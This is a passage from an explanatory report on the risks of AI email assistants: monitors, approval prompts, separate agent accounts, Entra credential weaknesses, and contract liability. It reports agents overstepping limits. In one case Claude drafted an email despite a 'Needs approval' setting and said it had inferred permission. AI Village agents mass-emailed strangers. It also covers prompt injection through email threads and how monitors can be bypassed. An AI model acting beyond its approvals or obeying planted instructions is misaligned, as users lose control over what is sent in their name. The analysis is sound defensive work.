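| Operation | Reply | Pass |
| Destination | The supplier's orders address | Pass |
| Revocation | Dana hasn't cancelled anything | Pass |

The email goes out, and the supplier books express freight.

A better monitor wouldn't help if it still ignored what a message contains and how long it is. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for secrets. If such a monitor allows a harmless message to some destination, it must also allow a message containing a secret to go there when the agent, purpose, labels and operation are the same, because it can't distinguish the two messages. An outsider who can read that destination can then read the secret. The same reasoning applies to mistakes, so a monitor that allows "We confirm delivery on 3 April" must also allow "We confirm delivery on 4 March".

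An attacker can also exploit the access that remains. If a criminal has taken over the supplier's mailbox, they are now one of Dana's two permitted recipients. The narrow grant still protects her customer list and other suppliers, but an instruction planted in the thread could get the assistant to agree to new payment terms.

The researchers recommend combining the monitor with a content check. Google offers such a check for Workspace Studio on some plans, and it can block a flow or require a review depending on the data the flow used and who will see the result. In the DelegateGuard tests, the content filter also blocked four out of five legitimate tasks. These checks look for sensitive material. A delivery date proposed by the supplier isn't sensitive, so it gives a filter for confidential data no reason to block it.

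Checking values, as ScopeGate does for payments, comes closer. ScopeGate can enforce a refund limit because the amount arrives as a separate number, but the date in Dana's email is part of a sentence. The assistant's maker could replace the general reply tool with one for confirming deliveries, which takes an order number and a date and inserts them into a fixed text. Ordinary software could then compare the date with the purchase order and refuse any date before April.

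That would have stopped this mistake, but it would also make the assistant much less useful, since most of Dana's correspondence doesn't fit a form. And a rule that only excludes dates before April could still miss a misread date. If the supplier had written 05/04 to mean 5 April and the assistant had read it as 4 May, the date would have passed, and the supplier could have sent the hinges a month late.

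## Does asking the user before each action prevent mistakes?

Dana can spot a wrong date in an email, which a monitor that ignores the email's content can't do. If she had seen "We confirm delivery on 4 March" before it went to the hinge supplier, she might have noticed that the date was a month early. Whether asking her would have helped depends on what makes the assistant ask and how closely she reads.

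### Telling the model to ask

Dana could tell her assistant to check with her before sending anything. That works as long as the instruction stays in the model's context and the model interprets it as she intended. Summer Yue gave her agent a similar instruction, and the software apparently lost it when it summarised their conversation.

Some developers put the instruction in the tool's description instead. Glama's *send-email*, a directory entry for an independent developer's Gmail tool, includes an instruction for the model to show the user an email's details before sending it. The tool takes recipients, a subject, the text and optional recipients to copy, all labelled "confirmed". None of these inputs records the user's answer, so a model can make the same call without checking with the user first.

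An approval gate is a check outside the model that holds an action, such as sending an email, until a person allows it. The gate works even if the model no longer has any of its instructions.

Users can't always tell which of the two they have. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was selected, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does no harm, and Anthropic may have changed this since, but the setting's name didn't suggest that a model might decide when it applied.

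ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked before every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking.

### Two gates from Google

Google has built user confirmations into its Workspace MCP servers. Its documentation includes a guide to handling approvals through "form elicitation", a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets a server put a question to the user in the middle of a tool call. For an email from Dana's assistant, it works like this:

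1. The model calls the tool for sending.
2. Google's server pauses the call and sends a question back to the assistant's software.
3. The software shows Dana the recipients, and she allows or refuses the message.
4. The server sends the email or drops it. Her answer covers this one send, so the next email brings a new prompt.

Google's server sends the question, so Google decides which tools trigger it, and nothing the model writes can bypass it. But the assistant's software displays the question and returns the answer. A careless or dishonest maker could return "allow" without showing Dana anything, and Google's server couldn't directly detect this. The question also doesn't appear when an agent sends mail through Google's older programming interface or through Dana's browser.

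The other confirmation check is in Workspace Studio, and the organisation's administrators control it. Google says administrators can require users to confirm any step that shares data externally, and can disable some kinds of step altogether.

If Dana's employer had switched this on and she had built a flow for delivery confirmations, the email to Italy would have been held until she approved it. But the rule covers only messages that leave the organisation, so the same wrong date could have gone to her own warehouse without her approval, and the warehouse could still have hired a forklift for the wrong day.

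### How closely people read prompts

Most of the evidence comes from programmers. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic then made an automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

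A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 0.5% of an agent's actions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve the other 99.5%. To find out whether reviewers catch wrong actions, someone has to show them some.

Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

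The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. The drop during a session is harder to dismiss on these grounds, and it fits older research. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, and others in which phone users paid little attention to app permissions and often misunderstood them.

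Some users let agents act without asking them at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. Because all the reports involve damage, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

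### From code to email

A purchasing manager reading an email to a supplier is better able to catch a mistake than a programmer reading a line of code. She understands the text, knows the supplier, and sees far fewer prompts than the dozens or hundreds a day that Anthropic describes. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users who reject a plan may just want a different one, but the gap suggests that people engage more with something they can read and care about.

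People probably catch more mistakes in emails than the low catch rates for code suggest. But a missed mistake can do more harm in an email, because Dana can't take back a sent email, while a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, comes closer to Dana's situation. The study had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

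| Arrangement | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model lets some actions through and asks about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

Even the people who saw every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding the phone call, they approved about a third of the unrequested actions. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to touch.

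The study took about 11 minutes, with no real money or mail at stake, and tested whether people refuse something they didn't ask for. But Dana wanted the delivery confirmed. To catch the mistake, she would have had to spot one wrong detail in an email she was expecting, which seems harder.

### A reviewer who catches 60%

Take the assistant from the earlier example, which performs 800 actions a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong. If Dana reviews every action and catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the chance that at least one gets through is:

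*1 − (1 − 0.005 × (1 − c))⁸⁰⁰*

| Share caught | Wrong actions that get through per month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% |
| 13.6% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 33% |

The 60% catch rate is invented. The people in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action happened to block 60% of unrequested actions, which is a different task from finding errors. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's experiment.

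The fall from 98% to 80% in the chance of any error during the month understates the value of reviewing. Dana still prevents 60% of the wrong actions, and one of those might have been the express freight. But she can't count on an error-free month. To bring the chance of any error below 5%, she would have to catch nearly 99% of the wrong actions.

The formula also assumes that Dana's misses are independent. If she misreads the date 03/04 the same way the assistant does, she will approve that mistake every time, however carefully she checks.

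People in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that rate, 40 prompts a day would take Dana a little over five minutes, so the total time isn't the main obstacle. The bigger problem is that eight seconds is hardly enough to open the supplier's message and compare the dates.

### What the prompt has to show

A prompt can help with an error only if it shows Dana the detail that is wrong. For the five kinds of error that agents make without an attacker, she would need to see different things:

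| Error | What Dana needs to see |
|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | Every full address, including copies, with a mark on any she has never written to |
| Wrong content | The whole text, next to the message or record it relies on |
| Wrong scope | How many items will change, and whether the change will go on affecting later mail |
| Acting too early | The instruction or fact that makes the action due now |
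| False report of completion | A record from the mailbox itself, since there is no action to approve |

A list of recipients, as in Google's prompt, would help if the assistant picked the wrong Marco, but not with the hinges, where the address was right. To catch that mistake, Dana would have needed to see "4 March" next to the supplier's "03/04" and the delivery date on her purchase order.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* criticises prompts that display a command instead of its effect. A short, routine-looking command can run a long script that the user never sees. An email prompt would have the same problem if it showed Dana a filter's search terms but not the 300 messages from a small supplier that match them.

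Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend letting users reject either one action or the whole approach. If Dana only clicks "Refuse" on the email, without indicating that the date is wrong, the assistant may put the same date in a calendar invitation.

### Asking only about some actions

Because users become less attentive as prompts repeat, it seems sensible to ask only before actions that reach outsiders, affect many items at once or can't be undone. An agent could then label a message without asking, but would need approval to write to a supplier.

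Suppose that 8 of the assistant's 40 daily actions, or 160 a month, go outside the company. If Dana gets a prompt for all 40 and catches 60% of the errors, the chance that at least one wrong action reaches an outsider in a month is about 27%. If she gets only the 8 prompts and reads them well enough to catch 90%, the chance falls to about 8%. But nobody then checks the other 640 monthly actions, so the expected number of internal errors that get through rises from 1.3 to 3.2 a month. The number of external actions and both catch rates are invented, but for someone in Dana's job, prompting only for external actions looks worthwhile.

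The case for fewer prompts depends on the user reading each one more carefully, and Yan's results don't support that. The two groups with 10 or 11 prompts blocked no more than the group with 18. This doesn't settle the matter, because a day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to set in.

The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan can't say why they approved so many. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully random. Participants felt in control under all three arrangements, so Dana's own sense of control would be a poor guide to how well she is protected.

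Any rule for skipping prompts will also let some harmful actions through. A rule that requires prompts only for "external, bulk or irreversible" actions could miss an edit to Dana's own calendar, which looks internal but can send a notice to twelve people. It could also miss a mail filter, which is a single change she can delete at any time but can discard a supplier's mail for months before she finds it. Software has trouble with these categories too. Yan had a language model sort tools by their consequences and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

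The alternative is to have a model judge each action. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the experiment with the paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, missing 17% of them.

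Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Dana's request to "deal with routine confirmations" could be mistaken in the same way for consent to the email of 4 March. The company acknowledges that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

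The check is also unlikely to catch a misread date. Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not what the tools return, to keep instructions planted in those results from influencing it. If the version in Claude's other apps works the same way, it would receive "We confirm delivery on 4 March" but not the supplier's email, so it could not compare the dates.

Yan suggests replacing some prompts with narrow rules. After Dana has approved many emails to one recipient, for example, the assistant could offer to stop asking about that recipient while still asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked. The hinge supplier is one of Dana's most regular contacts, so it would be among the first recipients the assistant stopped asking about.

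## Should an agent have its own email account instead?

Even with a narrower grant and approval prompts, the assistant would write to the hinge supplier as Dana. Her employer could instead give it an agent account with its own mailbox and identity, much as it would set up an account for a new purchasing clerk. The confirmation of 4 March would then have come from an address like purchasing-agent@cabinets.example, and the assistant couldn't read Dana's mail unless someone gave it access. Microsoft and Google were both testing such accounts with customers in 2026.

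### Microsoft's three modes

Microsoft distinguishes three ways for an agent to use mail, files and other content in Microsoft 365. An agent that acts on behalf of a user uses that person's rights, as Dana's assistant does now. An agent that acts as an application has its own permissions, which aren't limited by any user's rights. An agent with its own user identity has an account in the company's directory and can use whatever people have given that account access to.

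Microsoft describes access on behalf of a user as "ephemeral" and an agent's own access as "persistent, accumulative". "Ephemeral" slightly understates how long access on behalf of a user can last, since an assistant with a refresh token can keep it for months.

### How an agent gets a mailbox

Companies that use Microsoft 365 manage their accounts and sign-ins in a system called Entra. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the documentation for a preview that may still change, describes how an agent becomes a user there:

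1. A developer registers a *blueprint*, a template that defines the agent's permissions and how it signs in.
2. The company creates an instance of the agent from the blueprint. One blueprint can have many instances.
3. The instance asks Entra to create an *agentic user*, an account that the directory marks as an agent's. Each instance can have only one, and nobody can transfer it to another instance.
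4. The company assigns the account a licence that includes email. The mailbox usually appears within 15 minutes, though it can take a day.

An agent with its own account can send email and create meetings from its own mailbox. Colleagues can find it in the organisation chart and mention it by name in documents and in Teams, Microsoft's chat program.

An agentic user can't have a password, a passkey or a second sign-in factor, and Microsoft exempts it from the rule that users must present a second factor. Because the agent has no password, nobody can trick it into typing one on a fake website. But if a thief obtains the credentials it does use, which belong to the blueprint, there is no second factor to stop the thief.

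### Why the access accumulates

A new agent account can read almost nothing. Suppose Dana gives the purchasing agent her supplier quotes, the sales team shares its customer price list, and the warehouse manager forwards an email about a driver's sick leave so that the agent can plan around it. Each of them has a good reason. The agent now has all of it:

*agent's access = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ*

S₁ is what the first colleague has shared, S₂ is what the second has shared, and ∪ means the sets are combined. At an invented rate of two items a week each, twelve people would give the agent 1,152 items in 48 weeks. The total falls only if someone removes something, and people rarely do that. Dana can stop sharing a file, but the agent's mailbox keeps its own copy of any email she has forwarded.

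Microsoft warns that anyone who can interact with such an agent may get answers based on its full access, unless the company adds safeguards. A trainee who asks when the cabinet doors are coming might learn why the driver is away. Kolhe's rule for shared channels is that an agent uses only what every reader may see. The rule matters more here than for Dana's current assistant, which mostly reports to Dana, who may see everything it reads.

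Microsoft's sensitivity labels apply to agents with their own identities, as do its information barriers, which keep certain groups from exchanging data. Before Microsoft's own Sales Development Agent answers a customer, software outside the model removes unrelated or sensitive information about other deals. Microsoft doesn't enforce anything similar inside other companies' agents while they run, but an administrator can block an agent that doesn't support the required controls.

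Microsoft also advises new users to start with material that isn't sensitive. The advice is sensible but hard to keep following, because the warehouse manager who forwards one email doesn't know what other people will ask the agent next month.

### Google's coworker agents

On 8 October 2026, Google Cloud's chief executive, Kurian (2026), introduced the Gemini agent in *Gemini at Work 2026*. The agent works inside Gmail, Calendar and Google's other office programs, with the same memory in each. According to Dotson (2026), in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work*, it can create smaller "coworker" agents, each with its own identity, storage and email address of the form @agents.company.com.

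Dotson reports that these coworkers have access only to the context that the user or team members provide. The same article describes the Gemini agent as keeping a single set of memories across all its sub-agents, and it isn't obvious how that limit works with a shared memory. If Dana's private correspondence were in the shared memory, a coworker agent might be able to use it even if she never provided it. Dana's employer should find out whether this can happen before creating any coworker agents.

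At launch, Google had opened the Gemini agent only to enterprise customers in a private preview. Google had not announced whether other users would get it, according to Sood (2026) in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*.

### The two arrangements compared

For Dana, the choice between delegated access and an agent account comes down to this:

| | Delegated access to Dana's account | An account for the agent |
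|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Whatever Dana can, within the scopes | Its own mailbox, and whatever people share with it or send to it |
| Whose name do recipients see? | Dana's | The agent's |
| How does the access end? | Dana or an administrator revokes the grant | An administrator disables or deletes the account |
| What do the logs show? | Dana's account, usually with the application's identifier | The agent as a user in its own right |
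| What if colleagues share files? | It can read files they share with Dana, if a scope covers files, until she loses access | It keeps files they share with it, and may use them in answers to others |

Dana's old mail is clearly safer if the agent has its own account. A planted instruction can't make the agent forward an eight-year-old email about her sick leave if that email isn't in its mailbox.

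But an agent with only its own mailbox can't sort Dana's morning messages, and she wanted an assistant partly for that. The suppliers would have to write to the agent, or Dana would have to forward their emails, which might not be much quicker than answering them.

Revocation is simpler in one way. In Entra, deleting the agent's instance also deletes its user account, so the company doesn't have to find and remove the account separately. Dana probably can't delete the instance herself, though, whereas she can remove an assistant from her own Google account in a minute. The company should save the agent's correspondence before deleting the account, since the mailbox may hold the only full record of what the agent agreed with a supplier.

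A separate account improves the logs most for an agent that works in a browser, because the mail service then records the agent's actions under its own account instead of Dana's. The logs may get worse in another way if several colleagues share the agent. The company could see that the purchasing agent had confirmed 4 March but might need the agent's own records to find out who had asked it to.

### One credential for many agents

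Compass Security spent about two weeks in 2026 testing how Entra handles agents. It found that only the blueprint has credentials, while the individual agents have the permissions. To sign in as an agent, the software presents the blueprint's credential, receives a temporary token for that agent and exchanges it for a token that works with a service such as email.

Anyone who steals the blueprint's credential can therefore do the same for every agent created from it. If Dana's employer had made 30 agents from one blueprint, for purchasing, sales, repairs and so on, one theft could expose all 30. In the tests, a blueprint's owner could also add a new credential to it, so an attacker who took over the account of an employee who had once set up a pilot could sign in as the pilot's agents.

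If an outside vendor supplies the agent, the blueprint and its credential can stay in the vendor's own system, outside Dana's company. Anyone who has the credential can then sign in at every customer that has approved the blueprint. Compass Security also found that such a blueprint can always create more agents in the customer's system, even when the administrator's screen doesn't show that permission. The new agents can inherit permissions that the customer approved for the blueprint.

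This resembles the Drift theft, in which attackers took tokens for hundreds of companies from one vendor. Delegated access thus has a similar weakness, so it is more useful to compare what a thief can reach. Dana's token opens her mailbox, while the purchasing agent's account opens the agent's mailbox and everything colleagues have shared with it. That may be much less than Dana's mailbox holds in the first month and more after two years.

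Microsoft blocks some of the most dangerous permissions. An agent can't become a Global Administrator, who controls a company's whole Microsoft system, but it can become an Exchange Administrator, who manages the company's email. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent, Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the allowed permissions may be harmless, but six of them could help an attacker take over a company's system, and at least one allows much the same changes as a permission that Microsoft blocks.

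An administrator may also have trouble seeing what an agent can do. Permissions inherited from the blueprint don't appear in the agent's own directory entry, so the administrator also has to check the blueprint and the company's approval of it. Compass Security publishes a free tool that does this. Each agent must have a sponsor, a named person connected with it, but in the tests sponsors could only add more sponsors. If Dana were the purchasing agent's sponsor, she couldn't change its permissions.

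These results come from a short study of a product that was changing quickly. Compass Security did not test Conditional Access rules, which a company can use to restrict sign-ins and which might stop some thieves. Its demonstrations also used powerful permissions that an agent for confirming deliveries does not need. The finding about blueprints is harder to dismiss, because it follows from where Microsoft put the credentials.

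### Does a separate account end the inheritance?

An agent with its own account is at first partly limited to its own permissions, reputation and contacts, which is an argument for separate accounts. However, Dana's employer could easily undo this separation.

To sort Dana's morning mail, an agent with its own account would still need access to her mailbox. Microsoft lets such an agent also act on behalf of a user and reach things such as the user's emails, calendar and files. The agent then has Dana's access in addition to its own. An administrator might also be able to give the agent's account direct rights over her mailbox, since Compass Security found that agentic users seem to behave like ordinary users, although it didn't test this extensively. If those rights included Send As rather than Send on Behalf, the supplier would again see only Dana's name.

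Even with its own address, the agent still inherits much of the trust people place in the company. Its mail carries the signature of the company's domain, just as Dana's does. Google's form of address uses a subdomain, agents.cabinets.example, but this normally aligns with cabinets.example, so the mail can pass the same checks. The supplier's planner may also see only a display name, especially on a phone. If that name is "Cabinets Purchasing", the planner could reasonably take the message for a decision by the company.

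Inside the company, the agent even gains some standing. It has an internal address and a place in the organisation chart, and a warehouse worker who looks it up finds an entry much like a colleague's. The internal address alone may make people less careful, as the phishing experiment with students suggested. A display name such as "Purchasing agent (AI)" would at least tell them that it isn't a person.

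A separate account changes the agent's links to other people and systems. Emails with codes for Dana's other accounts go to her mailbox, so the agent no longer receives them. The delivery meeting she organised is safer too. If the agent were only a guest, it could propose 12 June but not move the meeting for everyone, so Dana would have seen the wrong date before it reached the room's calendar or the door supplier.

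If the agent organises the meeting, though, the same rule prevents Dana, as a guest, from correcting the date for the other attendees. She has to get the agent to do it, or find someone with rights to the agent's calendar, while the haulier rearranges its trucks.

Outsiders can also still reach the agent. Its address has to be public enough for suppliers to use, so an attacker can email it planted instructions. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had their own mailboxes and still obeyed strangers.

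### The emails to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email thanking him for decades of work. The sender was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", at claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the email and Pike's furious, profane reply on social media.

The email came from AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals while the public watches their screens. That day's goal was to do "random acts of kindness", according to Gizmodo. The agents took this to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, according to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, and the developer Dan Abramov complained. The agents then began designing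 ways to ask for people's consent first.

The address and display name on the email to Pike both identified the model, so it was clear that a person hadn't written it. Dana's suppliers can't tell this from her assistant's emails. The separate account also kept hundreds of emails from going out under the name of someone who had never read them. It didn't stop the agents from sending them, because an agent's account can email strangers as easily as a person's can.

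A separate account may even make people less likely to review an agent's emails before they are sent. If the thank-you notes had gone out under the name of Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, he would have had a strong personal reason to read them first. Gizmodo reports that Binksmith acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of observing how agents pursue such goals.

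An unwanted thank-you email takes up little of the recipient's time. In May 2026, Willison discussed a case closer to Dana's work, in which an agent running a café in Stockholm often corrected its ordering mistakes by sending suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison considers this worse than the email to Pike because the suppliers had to deal with errors that no person at the café had checked. He argues that such experiments need a human to review outgoing actions that affect others.

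Google Workspace and Exchange both let administrators restrict which addresses particular accounts may write to. Dana's employer could limit the purchasing agent's account to her 40 regular suppliers, provided the service treats the agent like an ordinary user. The same limit on Dana's own account would stop her from emailing anyone new. The mail server would enforce the agent's limit even if an attacker controlled the model or had stolen the token. A list like that would have stopped AI Village's agents from emailing Pike, but it would not have blocked emails to the Stockholm café's suppliers, who would have been on it.

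## Who is answerable for what the agent sends?

After the confirmation of 4 March, the hinge supplier sends Dana's employer an invoice for express freight. The employer may blame the assistant's maker, and the maker will probably point to the terms Dana accepted when she signed up. Who has to pay depends partly on the country, and courts have decided few cases about AI agents. In the examples here, Dana's company is in Massachusetts.

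### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts. Dana is her employer's agent when she orders hinges. Her *actual authority* covers what her employer has expressly or implicitly allowed her to do.

Dana has *apparent authority* to place an order if the supplier reasonably believes she may place it and that belief comes from something her employer did, such as making her purchasing manager and paying for her earlier orders. If her employer has privately limited her to $20,000 per order and she orders doors for $25,000, the order can still bind the company because the supplier didn't know about the limit.

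An AI assistant can't have actual or apparent authority because it isn't a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An employer can sometimes escape a contract by showing that the employee who made it had neither kind of authority. Dana's employer can't use that defence here, even though nobody authorised the assistant to bring the delivery forward. The main issue is instead whether the message counts as the act of the person who used the assistant.

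### The rules on electronic agents

In most of the United States, it does. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Dana's assistant fits the act's definition of an electronic agent, which is a program that can start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual".

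Under the Act, an email is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the official comments, includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The comments give three examples of emailed purchase orders that are attributable to the buyer. In the first, the buyer types their own name. In the second, an authorised employee types the buyer's name, and in the third, a computer sends the order when stock runs low. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing an order to a machine instead of the person operating it.

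Dana's employer also couldn't get out of the contract by proving that she was in a meeting. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

The Act applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, but years of ordering by email would normally show such an agreement. Its drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A court could therefore treat a language model differently from a stock-control program, though the drafters' reason for attributing messages to the user applies to both.

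UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It also has a rule for surprises, under which the other party can't rely on the action if both of these are true:

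- The user could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The second condition protects suppliers. If an order astonishes Dana but looks normal to the supplier, her company still has to honour it.

### An order for 2,000 doors

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to reorder cabinet doors from a supplier that is also in Massachusetts. She wants 200, as in most months, but the assistant orders 2,000.

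The Uniform Act has a rule for errors, which the Massachusetts Legislature enacted as *Section 10*. It lets an individual avoid the effect of their own error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. This rule might have helped Dana if she had typed 2,000 into the supplier's ordering bot and it hadn't shown her a confirmation screen.

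It doesn't help when Dana's own assistant makes the mistake. The official comments call that a "system error" and leave it to the general law of mistake, unless the two companies had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. The distinction is reasonable because the supplier didn't choose her assistant and can't add a confirmation screen to it.

Under general US contract law, a company that alone made a mistake can undo the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, seriously upset the bargain to its disadvantage, and was not a risk it had taken on. In addition, either it must be unconscionable to enforce the contract, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. So the result depends heavily on what the supplier could reasonably believe:

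| What happens | What the supplier could reasonably believe | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant orders 250 doors | Dana needs a few more than usual | The contract binds her company |
| It orders 2,000 | The number may well be a mistake | Her company has a good case for undoing the contract |
| It orders 2,000, and answers "Yes, that's correct" when the supplier asks | Dana has checked the number | The contract probably binds her company |
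| It orders 250, but Dana phones before the supplier accepts | She has changed her mind | There is no contract, because an order is normally only an offer |

These are predictions from general rules. In the second case, the supplier could argue that Dana's company took on the risk by letting the assistant send orders that no one had read. Carelessness alone doesn't usually prevent a company from undoing a contract, but a company that knows its information is incomplete and goes ahead anyway may have to bear the risk. The supplier's argument would be stronger if the assistant's maker had warned Dana about such errors and she had still chosen "Allow all actions".

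Dana's company can improve its position by agreeing with its regular suppliers that they will, for example, phone her about any order over 500 doors. The Act counts such a callback as a security procedure. If Dana's company followed the procedure but the supplier skipped a call that would have revealed the error, her company could avoid the order.

The supplier may also use software that accepts orders without anyone reading them. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the profiting program's programmer knew when writing it. They found that the programmer had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. This test suits a program with fixed pricing rules but is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer decided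 in advance how it would respond to an order for 2,000 doors.

Dana's employer has a better argument about the express freight than it might seem. The supplier had offered 3 April, written as 03/04, and received the reply "We confirm delivery on 4 March". People don't usually confirm a date that nobody has proposed, so the supplier could have suspected a misreading. Since the sale is between the United States and Italy, the UN convention on international sales of goods would normally apply, unless the companies have excluded it. Under the convention, if the supplier couldn't have known what Dana's company intended, the email means what a reasonable supplier would have understood it to mean. The convention largely leaves mistake to national law. Italian law lets a party annul a contract for an essential error that the other party could have recognised, so the result might be similar there.

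### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travellers going to a relative's funeral. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

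The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not on a contract with the chatbot. Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning suggests how a supplier could claim for a loss even if the assistant's email created no contract. Dana's employer might reply that Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website, whereas Dana connected the assistant herself. That reply would be weak if the employer had allowed her to use the assistant for supplier mail.

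California has since restricted a broader version of Air Canada's defence. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of the fault lies with others. If California law applied to the freight dispute, neither Dana's employer nor the assistant's maker could use the assistant's autonomy as a defence, but the law doesn't determine which of them should pay.

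### When the service objects: Facebook v. Power Ventures

Dana's permission covers her own account, but a service may still refuse to let her agent in. In the United States, such disputes often involve the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts and messages from several social networks in one place. In 2008, it used consenting users' accounts to send their Facebook friends invitations to the site. Facebook sent Power a letter demanding that it stop, and blocked its IP address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

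In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power had violated the CFAA. Users' permission might have been enough at first, but it was not enough after Facebook expressly refused access. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The friend has consented, but the bank can still refuse entry. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

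### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. On the facts before the court, only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon.

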